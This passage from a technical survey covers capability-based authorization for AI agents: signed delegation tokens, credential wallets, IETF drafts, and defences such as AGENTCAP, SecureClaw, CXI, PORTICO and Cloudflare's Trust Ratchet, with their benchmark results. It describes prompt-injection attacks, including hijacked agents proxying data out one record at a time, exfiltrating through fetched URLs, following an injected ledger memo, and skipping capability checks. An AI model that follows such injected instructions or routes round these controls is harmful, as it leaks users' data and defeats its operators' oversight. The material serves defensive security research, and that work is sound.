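### What a written grant makes possible

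Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate this kind of delegation with a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The user gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a signed token with a budget of $5,000 and permission to delegate. Atlas gives a flight agent, Skyway, a narrower token that lets it search for flights and hold seats worth up to $1,500. A hotel agent gets a similar token. Once the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes these tokens and issues new ones that allow payment of the exact amounts.

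The airline can check that each token in the chain only narrows the one before it. The agents can run on different companies' servers and use different software, because the chain contains the evidence of what the user allowed. With live references, the agents would all need to use the same reference protocol.

Like E's saved references, a written grant survives a crash. If Skyway's server restarts while the user is considering the plan, Skyway can read its token from disk and carry on.

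Some signed tokens also work without a network. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a system for disaster zones and censored networks in which a verifier decides whom to trust using only the signed tokens it already has. Revocation is also a signed token, so it takes effect only when that token reaches the verifier. If an aid agency cancels a driver's pass in the morning, a depot that has been offline since the night before will still accept the pass.

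### When the string reaches the model

These benefits come from making the grant something a program can copy, so an agent can leak a macaroon from its context like any other secret. Narrowing what the token permits limits the damage, since a token that only allows reading one file for a minute is much less useful to a thief than an API key. Tying the token to a private key helps more, but then the key has to stay out of the context.

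In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft that Karp edits for DIF, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues write that all forms of capabilities depend on secrets. They doubt that agents can keep those secrets from someone with a cleverer version of the prompt "Tell me your private key". Tokens and certificates do depend on secrets, but KeyKOS capabilities, which are called keys, do not. Jonathan Shapiro points out in *Comparing capability systems* that an attacker who used Spectre to read the bits of a KeyKOS key could do nothing with them.

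The report mentions Karp's proposal for an Agent Policy Enforcer, an ordinary program that keeps all the secrets and uses them for the agent. Subramanian and Sengupta's credential wallet works similarly. It is a separate process that holds the user's keys and signed credentials. Suppose Skyway has to show an airline that the user can afford a ticket:

1. Skyway asks the wallet to contact the airline.
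2. The airline sends a challenge that works only once.
3. The wallet checks its policy and creates a proof that reveals only what the airline needs to know.
4. The wallet sends the proof to the airline.

The wallet uses different identifiers for the airline and the hotel, so the two companies cannot easily link their records of the user. Subramanian and Sengupta also recommend that the wallet give the same message for every refusal, because a hijacked agent could otherwise learn the policy by trying different requests.

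They write that a secure module of this kind can make leaks through the model context "impossible by construction". That may be true of the private keys, but their own list of remaining risks is longer:

- An agent may reveal a lot about the user through many small disclosures. The wallet can limit how often it answers, or ask the user to approve each one.
- A proof may pass through the model context. To avoid this, the wallet should send proofs directly and tell the agent only whether they succeeded.
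- The model may get hold of the service's challenge. The service could deliver it another way, such as by a QR code or a second device.
- Someone may manipulate the wallet's settings screen to loosen its policy. Changes should need confirmation on a second device.
- The wallet may use a credential that the issuer has revoked, unless it checks the credential's status first.
- An unusual combination of facts may identify the user even if the proofs cannot be linked. Cryptography cannot fix this, so the wallet should disclose as little as possible.

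Several of these remedies need a person to scan or approve something, which reduces the benefit of having an agent. Subramanian and Sengupta report no experiments, so it is unclear how often people would have to step in.

### AGENTCAP

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, did test a system with signed capabilities. In AGENTCAP, a policy engine issues a new token for each approved tool call, and a gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. One of their example policies covers bank transfers:

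1. The model proposes a transfer and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. The policy engine checks that the policy allows this purpose, that the agent has already obtained permission to read the balance, and that the agent would not end up with a forbidden combination of permissions.
3. It also checks where the recipient's name came from. If the name appears only in untrusted text, such as an incoming message, the engine refuses.
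4. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that allows one transfer within 30 seconds.
5. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining budget and the agent's identity, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token. It then forwards the call.

A thief who copied this token would have little time to use it and would also have to pass as the same agent.

Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or suspicious action. After two such actions the score is 0.39 and the agent can no longer write. After three it is 0.27 and the agent loses all access. This limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but an attacker who cannot steal anything might still disable the agent by getting it to make three forbidden requests.

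Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another test of prompt injection. Each cell shows the result without AGENTCAP, then with it:

| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% |
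| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 69.92% |

Without an attack, AGENTCAP reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Its checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds. Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy for each task, blocked about as many AgentDojo attacks with GPT-4o but completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack. Its policies often rejected legitimate calls whose details they did not cover.

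The reductions are large, but they probably overstate how well AGENTCAP would do elsewhere. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading descriptions of the benchmarks' tools and tasks, and a company would rarely have such a complete list of what its agents will be asked to do. They did freeze the policies before the tests, and they wrote no rules for particular attacks. However, they ran each condition only once, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

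The 33% figure for unprotected GPT-5.4 is also surprisingly high, given how well the same model resisted AgentDojo's Slack attacks in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Suresh and Gao ran the whole benchmark with the model's reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference.

The benchmarks also don't show how much the signed token contributes. In a separate scenario, a system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out, while AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls. Checking purpose and the source of each argument therefore seems to matter more than the short expiry. A broker could make the same checks and return an opaque handle, as CapSeal does.

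The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o mostly exploited gaps in the policies, such as an argument that nobody had marked as sensitive. Others only tried to make the agent write something, which a gateway for tool calls cannot prevent.

A signed token should be most useful when it crosses between organisations. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run agents to future work.

### Drafts for an internet standard

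Several people have proposed standards for this kind of delegation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In June 2026 its OAuth working group counted seven overlapping drafts on delegation and, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026), asked whether to combine them or whether it was too early. None of the drafts below is a standard, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it.

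Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, gives the most detailed design. The latest version is 01, from 15 June 2026, and it expires on 17 December. It works like this:

1. An issuer signs a root token for a coordinating agent. The token lists the tools the agent may call and the permitted arguments, and contains the agent's public key.
2. The coordinator writes a narrower token for a second agent, puts that agent's public key in it, and signs it with its own private key. If the root token allows transfers of up to $500, the new one might allow up to $100.
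3. The new token also contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a different chain.
4. To call a tool, the second agent signs a proof that covers the tool's name and the exact arguments.
5. The service checks the whole chain using only the issuer's public key.

Unlike a DPoP proof, this proof covers the call's arguments, so software that intercepts it cannot change them. Someone could still replay the same call for about a minute. Niyikiza therefore requires services to remember which proofs they have accepted for payments, deletions and other irreversible actions.

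When Niki Niyikiza announced the draft, Neil Madden asked why it did not use macaroons. Niyikiza replied in June 2026 that the service checking a token often belongs to a different organisation from the issuer and should not need the issuer's secret key. Madden also noted that when someone narrows a token, the wider parent token stays valid and travels along the chain. Niyikiza answered that a parent token is useless without its holder's private key. The design therefore depends on agents not sharing keys, and a thief who gets an agent's key can do everything that agent's token permits until the token expires.

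The draft has no way to revoke a single token. Niyikiza treats this as a tradeoff for offline checking and recommends short lifetimes. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September draft that builds a similar chain from existing OAuth parts, includes published lists of token status. These lists help only if the service has a recent copy.

The draft *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets a client pass on a narrower, key-bound token without contacting the issuer. Its version 03 expires on 25 January 2027. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) combines existing mechanisms so that agents never see the underlying OAuth tokens, much as the credential wallet would. It expires on 29 January. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), which expires on 4 March, describes the problem and requirements but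 does not propose a solution.

Outside the IETF, Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) suggests adding capabilities for individual tasks to A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate with one another. Developers could implement these as macaroons, signed certificates or opaque strings. During the transition, a server would fall back on ambient authority if a call arrived without a capability, so a hijacked agent could escape the limits by leaving the capability out.

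### Why a signature cannot enforce a shared budget

A chain of signatures can prove that someone authorised an agent to spend $2,500, but not how much the agent has already spent. Suppose two copies of a purchasing agent run at the same time, and each orders $2,000 of supplies from a different seller. Each seller sees a valid token and an order below the limit, but together the orders exceed it by $1,500.

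Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, calls a signed budget without a shared record "replayable budget metadata". The draft adds a single store that every party must consult:

1. Before an order, the seller's or buyer's software asks the store to reserve the money. The store refuses if too little is left.
2. After the order, the software confirms the spending.
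3. If the connection fails and nobody can tell whether the order went through, the store counts the money as spent.

Delegation moves money instead of copying the limit, so an agent that gives $1,000 of its $2,500 to a helper has $1,500 left. Many other designs only check that each helper's limit is no higher than its parent's, as does AGENTCAP's delegation rule. With only that check, Atlas could give its full $5,000 budget to both the flight agent and the hotel agent.

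The shared store rules out fully offline checking. Everyone who accepts the token must also use the same store, which is awkward for companies that do not trust one another. If they cannot agree on one, Schrock says they must name a single party allowed to carry out the spending, or admit that the limit applies to each party separately. Version 06 of the draft, from September 2026, is intended as an experimental specification and expires on 13 March 2027.

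### DIF's case for capabilities, and for adding identity

Bucci and colleagues favour checking whether a request is authorised over who sent it. They judge systems by seven features of sharing in the physical world, where people can share without delay, share only part of what they have, let others share it further, combine permissions from different sources, take a permission back, hold someone responsible, and do all this across organisations. Systems based on logins support these features poorly, so people share passwords instead.

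For the same reason, they oppose bans on passing on access, which people can get around by sharing credentials or proxying. They expect agents to share credentials more readily than people do, because the threat of punishment is unlikely to deter an agent.

In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, an article on DIF's blog, Deville argues that object capabilities alone are not enough. Part of the argument is about attribution. If 100 employees each start ten instances a day of each of three AI assistants, the company has 3,000 agents at work, but they may appear on GitHub only as the employees' accounts.

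The article also gives an example from Nicola Gallo, who co-chairs DIF's working group on agents. An agent books a rental car to match a flight, and then the flight becomes unavailable. The agent needs to cancel the car, but nobody could have authorized it in advance to cancel that particular booking, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad. Deville's solution is for the rental company to issue, with each booking, a signed credential that lets only the agent that made the booking cancel it.

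This objection to object capabilities is weaker than it seems. In E, the rental service could answer a booking request with a reference to a new object that can cancel only that booking. The agent would not need an identity, though it would need a saved reference if it might restart before the pickup date. Identity adds protection if the credential leaks, because a thief could not prove that it was the agent that made the booking.

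Another co-chair, Dmitri Zagidulin, raises what the article calls the "patchwork problem". An agent might get permission to read confidential files from one source and permission to post publicly from another, then combine them in a way that neither source intended. Bucci and colleagues count being able to combine permissions as a benefit, but also suggest ways to keep some permissions apart. AGENTCAP can refuse forbidden combinations because one policy engine has access to every permission in a session. When two permissions come from different companies, each company may be unaware of the permission the other granted. A common identifier for the agent would help only if the companies also shared their records.

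## What a hijacked agent can still do with a handle it cannot leak

An agent that holds a handle nobody can copy can still use it while following a stranger's instructions. Programmers met a version of this problem in the 1970s. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about it from Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

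Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, and it stored these records in SYSX, in a file called STAT. To let it update STAT, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

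It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. Forbidding writes to BILL would have protected only one of the sensitive files in SYSX, while forbidding writes to the whole directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there. The debugging output code had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence, and nobody could have noticed the problem without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

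Hardy traces the problem to the compiler holding two authorities, its own over SYSX and the user's over the user's files, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and at Hardy's last count they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT and the user would supply another for the debugging output, so the compiler would not need file names. A user who could not write to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

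### What capabilities fix, and what they leave to the model

An agent that follows an injected instruction is in much the same position as the compiler. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent used access supplied by the user on a target supplied by a stranger's issue. Capabilities prevent the simplest version of this, in which an attacker names something and the deputy uses its own access to act on it. They also limit the damage to what the agent's handles can reach.

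But Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a deputy can still be confused even without ambient authority. The deputy also has to keep track of what each grant is for. They compare a program that doesn't to someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens.

An ordinary compiler's code fixes which capability it uses for each kind of output. One line writes statistics using the capability for the statistics file, STAT, and another writes debugging output using the user's capability. Nothing the user types can swap them. In an agent, the model chooses a handle at each step after reading everything in its context, including text from strangers. If an agent did the compiler's job, a comment in the source code could tell it to send the debugging output to STAT, and it might comply, even though both handles were valid and neither had leaked.

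### Using a handle on a stranger's behalf

A hijacked agent can also use its handle on an attacker's behalf, even though it cannot pass the handle on. Suppose an agent has a handle to a customer database and answers messages from the public. An attacker asks it to look up customer 4711, and the agent replies with the record. The attacker then asks for customer 4712. The attacker can obtain the whole database this way, one record at a time, although the handle never leaves the agent.

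People can also act as proxies for each other, so the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* recommends a policy that asks them not to delegate, allows exceptions if they give a reason, and logs those exceptions. This suits employees, most of whom want to follow the rules, but a hijacked agent would give whatever reason the attacker suggested.

A ban on delegation therefore holds only if someone also restricts communication. Blocking the routes by which references travel, as E can, is not enough, because a proxy only needs to receive requests and send answers as data. A web page can contain the request, and the agent can put the answer in the address of the next page it fetches. Confinement of the kind KeyKOS offered would close such routes, but reading strangers' text and sending messages are a large part of what people want agents to do.

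Even so, an attacker with a proxy is worse off than one with a stolen key. Proxying ends when the agent stops or someone revokes the grant, while a copied key keeps working after both. Every request also has to pass through the broker or runtime behind the handle, which can log and limit requests. If the handle allows 20 calls, the attacker gets at most 20 answers from it. However, the requests will appear in the log under the agent's identity, not the attacker's, and revoking the grant does not bring back records the agent has already sent.

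### Approving one exact request

A broker can limit misuse further by approving each action separately. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system from June 2026 that assumes an attacker may fully control the agent. It keeps sensitive text away from the agent and lets a separate program, the executor, carry out any action that affects the outside world. In their example, an agent has to send an invoice to the person who approves payments:

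1. A trusted gateway fetches the invoice and stores it out of the agent's reach. The agent gets a reference ID, say `INV_42`, and a short summary: vendor A, $4.2k, due Friday.
2. The agent proposes sending `INV_42` to `approver@corp.com`.
3. The gateway adds the caller and the session, then writes out the whole request in a fixed form, including the recipient, the channel and the version of the invoice. It uses a secret key *k* to compute a code for the request: *h* = HMAC(*k*, request).
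4. A policy engine checks the request and, if it is acceptable, issues an approval for *h*.
5. The executor, which alone can use the email service, computes *h* again. It checks that the approval matches, is recent and has not been used before. Only then does it fetch the invoice and send it.

If the agent changes the recipient after step 4, the code changes and the executor refuses. The refusal can include a safer alternative, such as saving a draft. The reference ID is a context-bound handle because its record in the trusted store lists who may use it, in which session, until when and for which destinations.

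Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo, AgentLeak and Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of prompt injections. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, an old model that is easy to mislead:

| Test | Result measured | Unprotected | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 629 attacks | Attacks that succeeded | 31.48% | 0.64% |
| AgentDojo, 629 attacks | Tasks completed under attack | 47.22% | 56.60% |
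| AgentDojo, 97 tasks without attacks | Tasks completed | 70.10% | 60.82% |
| AgentLeak, 496 attacks | Cases with a leak | 93.95% | 3.23% |
| ASB, 2,000 attacks | Attacks that succeeded | 91.65% | 0% |
| ASB, 2,000 attacks | Tasks completed under attack | 0.85% | 88.90% |

The ASB result also held when GPT-5.6-Luna replaced the old model. The attacks succeeded 64.6% of the time without protection and never succeeded with it. In the same study, CaMeL blocked all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 31.0% of the tasks under attack.

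The tests also show that controlling actions and hiding data protect against different attacks. Faramesh, an earlier system that checks only actions, stopped every ASB attack too, but on AgentLeak it leaked as often as an unprotected agent. When Ma and Schmid switched off the reference IDs in SecureClaw, secrets appeared in messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacks. With the IDs on and the executor's checks off, none appeared. The executor's checks matter for attacks that use invalid requests. In a separate test, the executor refused all 25 requests with forged, altered or reused approvals or similar faults, and accepted all four valid ones.

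The policy permitted all four AgentDojo attacks that succeeded. In three, the attacker chose whom the action targeted, and in the fourth the agent changed the wrong item. Binding an approval to an exact request ensures that the executor does what the policy engine approved, but the policy engine can still approve the wrong request.

### What the summaries reveal

The agent needs some information to plan with, so SecureClaw's summaries release part of the protected data. Fixed rules keep up to eight items from each list and the first 512 characters of each text field, and replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with temporary tokens.

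To measure what gets through, Ma and Schmid made 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place, and checked whether the summaries differed too. The summaries differed in 35 pairs (28.7%). They hid every difference between ordinary email addresses or account numbers, and every difference beyond the length limits. They revealed every difference in a subject line, in the first 512 characters of a message or in the first eight items of a list. Many emails are shorter than 512 characters, so a password in one would probably reach the model.

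On AgentLeak, 15 of the 16 remaining leaks were in the agent's final answer. The test automatically confirmed the release of each answer, and a real user might have caught some of those leaks.

The gateway also has to recognise which data is sensitive. In a separate test, Ma and Schmid made it miss protected fields at random. Missing 1% of them led to leaks in 18 of 496 attacks, and missing 20% led to leaks in 85. Overprotection was much safer, since wrongly protecting up to 20% of the harmless fields caused no leaks and the agent still completed about 82% of its tasks. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper similarly depends on the operator choosing which data to protect, but it gives the model no summary.

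### Who chose the recipient?

An attacker who hijacks an agent that is allowed to send email can choose the recipient without breaking any rule about sending email. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, addresses this by tracing where each part of a request came from. An agent can properly use a log from a failed build to decide which file to repair, but it should not use the log to decide which tool to use or whether someone has approved the change. Santos-Grueiro calls it "authority laundering" when an agent bases such decisions on text that should only be evidence.

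The system, called CXI, has a gate that makes three checks before an action runs:

- Fields: did each sensitive part of the request, such as the tool, the recipient or the approval status, come from a source entitled to set it? A file path from a log can fill the path field once trusted code has checked it, but no other field.
- Effect: has trusted code authorised the exact result, such as the changes that a patch would make to a project?
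- Invocation: should the action happen now at all? This catches an injection that makes the agent repeat a legitimate payment.

The experiments show how much an agent's safety would otherwise depend on the model's choices. Santos-Grueiro offered open-weight models a choice between an authorised action and one whose details came straight from untrusted text. They chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 cases, or 67 when the prompt explained the policy. Commercial models chose it in 85 of 400 cases, and in none when the prompt explained the policy. A good prompt helps, but it isn't reliable enough to protect something like a bank account.

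With the gate in place, no unauthorised action ran in 400 coding tasks or 720 AgentDojo runs. The agents completed 231 of the coding tasks safely. Another 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output, and 61 because it did not authorise the effect. In the remaining 35, the action ran but did not do what the task required.

"Unauthorised" here means against the written policy, and policies are laborious to write. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action, with 149 fields between them, found 18 problems, half of them serious. One was a policy that accepted approval in ordinary prose, which an attacker can easily write. The gate also does not protect against actions that reach a tool by another route.

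### Grants that outlast their purpose

Coding agents often get broad access for a whole task even if they need part of it only briefly, so a grant that was appropriate at first can become inappropriate before the task ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) proposes a monitor called PORTICO that withdraws such access when its purpose ends. PORTICO enforces a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and when each grant should end.

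In the paper's example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with handles to `src/api.py` and its test, and permission to run that test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`, which the contract allows on request. PORTICO issues new handles tied to this grant.
4. It edits the file, and the tests pass.
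5. PORTICO cancels the new handles and removes them from the options it shows the model. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens.

The model cannot extend a grant by claiming that it still needs it. PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test it ran itself, a change of workflow stage or a decision by a person. A hijacked agent could presumably still keep a grant open for a while by leaving the tests broken.

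Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file whose grant should have ended, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write to a file through an old handle, while the other version blocked none. The results were the same in six cases where Qwen3-Coder 30B, a coding model, was told to reuse an old handle, which covered file changes, Git changes and network requests.

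These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never cancels a handle will accept an old one. They show that the mechanism works, but not how often a hijacked agent would exploit a leftover grant in practice. The case for hiding expired options from the model is also weak. In one set of tests, hiding them reduced the forbidden requests that the monitor had to block from 84 to 67. In another, the monitor blocked more requests when the options were hidden, 48 compared with 39.

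Agents complete fewer tasks when their access is withdrawn. On one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions, though some of those 180 strayed outside the task's limits. In a test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when grants never ended. Some grants ended too early, and the agent either had no way to renew them or did not ask. But an agent that could request nothing beyond its starting permissions completed only 21% of the first set, so temporary grants recovered most of the work that agent could not do.

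Cancelling a handle does not erase what the agent read through it, so a password read from `src/serialization.py` would stay in the model's context after the grant ended.

### Closing the exits before the data arrives

*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, Cloudflare, August 2026) proposes limiting where an agent can send data before giving it that data. An agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can copy out a table before controls designed for people react. The access model therefore evaluates each action based on the task's original permissions and what the task has already accessed.

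The Trust Ratchet keeps track of this. An operator decides in advance which data is protected and which permissions a task loses when it reads that data. Not even a person can restore those permissions during the task. Work that needs them has to start as a new, separately authorised task, and protected data passed to that task normally keeps its restrictions.

Silverlock's example is a finance team's agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night:

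1. The scheduler starts the task with a ten-minute limit. The agent may fetch the processor's report, read the two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance channel. Its token is bound to a key that the harness holds, and the model receives no general tool for web requests or messages.
2. The harness fetches the report but does not yet show it to the model, because the policy marks it as protected.
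3. The Trust Ratchet removes access to the processor and to support cases. The harness stops any work begun under the old rules, and the network layer closes the affected connections. Every component has to confirm the change. If one does not, the harness keeps the report back.
4. The harness gives the model the report, and the agent reads the ledgers.
5. A memo in one ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so. The harness refuses, although the task's original permissions included support cases. An attempt to connect directly fails at the network layer.
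6. A trusted program checks that the agent's result contains only a status and numerical totals, stores it and returns an ID. The agent can post only the result with that ID, and only to the finance channel.

This prevents proxying by blocking the agent's outbound communication once it has something worth sending. It resembles the *-property that Boebert thought capabilities could not enforce, except that the limits tighten as the task proceeds. A similar rule could have stopped the agent in the GitHub demonstration from posting publicly after it read the private repositories.

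The drawback in this example is that the agent has already lost the ability to open a support case when it reads the report, so if it finds a real discrepancy, someone has to start another task to raise it. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will block harmless work along with attacks, and suggests using the refusals to improve the rules for future tasks.

Data can still escape if an attacker has taken over the finance channel, if the permitted summary can hold too much information, or if some connection bypasses the controls. A hijacked agent might also post false totals, because the format check does not verify that they are correct.

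### What exists today

Companies can already build some of this. OAuth Token Exchange lets a service swap a broad credential for a narrower one that can expire when the task ends, and DPoP can bind the new token to the harness's key. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, so Silverlock adds that the harness must finalize the whole request before checking it, then send it unchanged. Harnesses can check tool calls, and networks can restrict destinations. Silverlock suggests starting with one agent, giving it a credential for each task instead of a permanent key, and routing its tool calls and network traffic through these controls.

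The Trust Ratchet is only a reference design. No existing standard describes its rules, how the harness and the network would share its state, or a common record of their actions. Developers can already cut off a Cloudflare sandbox's web access partway through a job, but they have to decide when. Silverlock reports no tests of the complete model, so it is unclear how often the model would interrupt ordinary work.

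The design also assumes that each task has one fixed set of permissions, which does not suit an agent shared by a team. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures but Bob may not, and the agent uses those figures to summarise a discussion for Alice. If Bob then asks a question and the agent draws on what it read for Alice, it leaks the figures without misusing any handle. Limiting the agent to what both of them may see prevents this but makes it less useful to Alice. Saved answers create the same problem, because an answer prepared for Alice may later go to Bob.

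Silverlock suggests labelling every item the agent reads with the permissions that allowed access to it, and checking those labels before each answer is sent. The model cannot be trusted to preserve the labels when it writes new text, so other software would have to track them. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to do this from start to finish.
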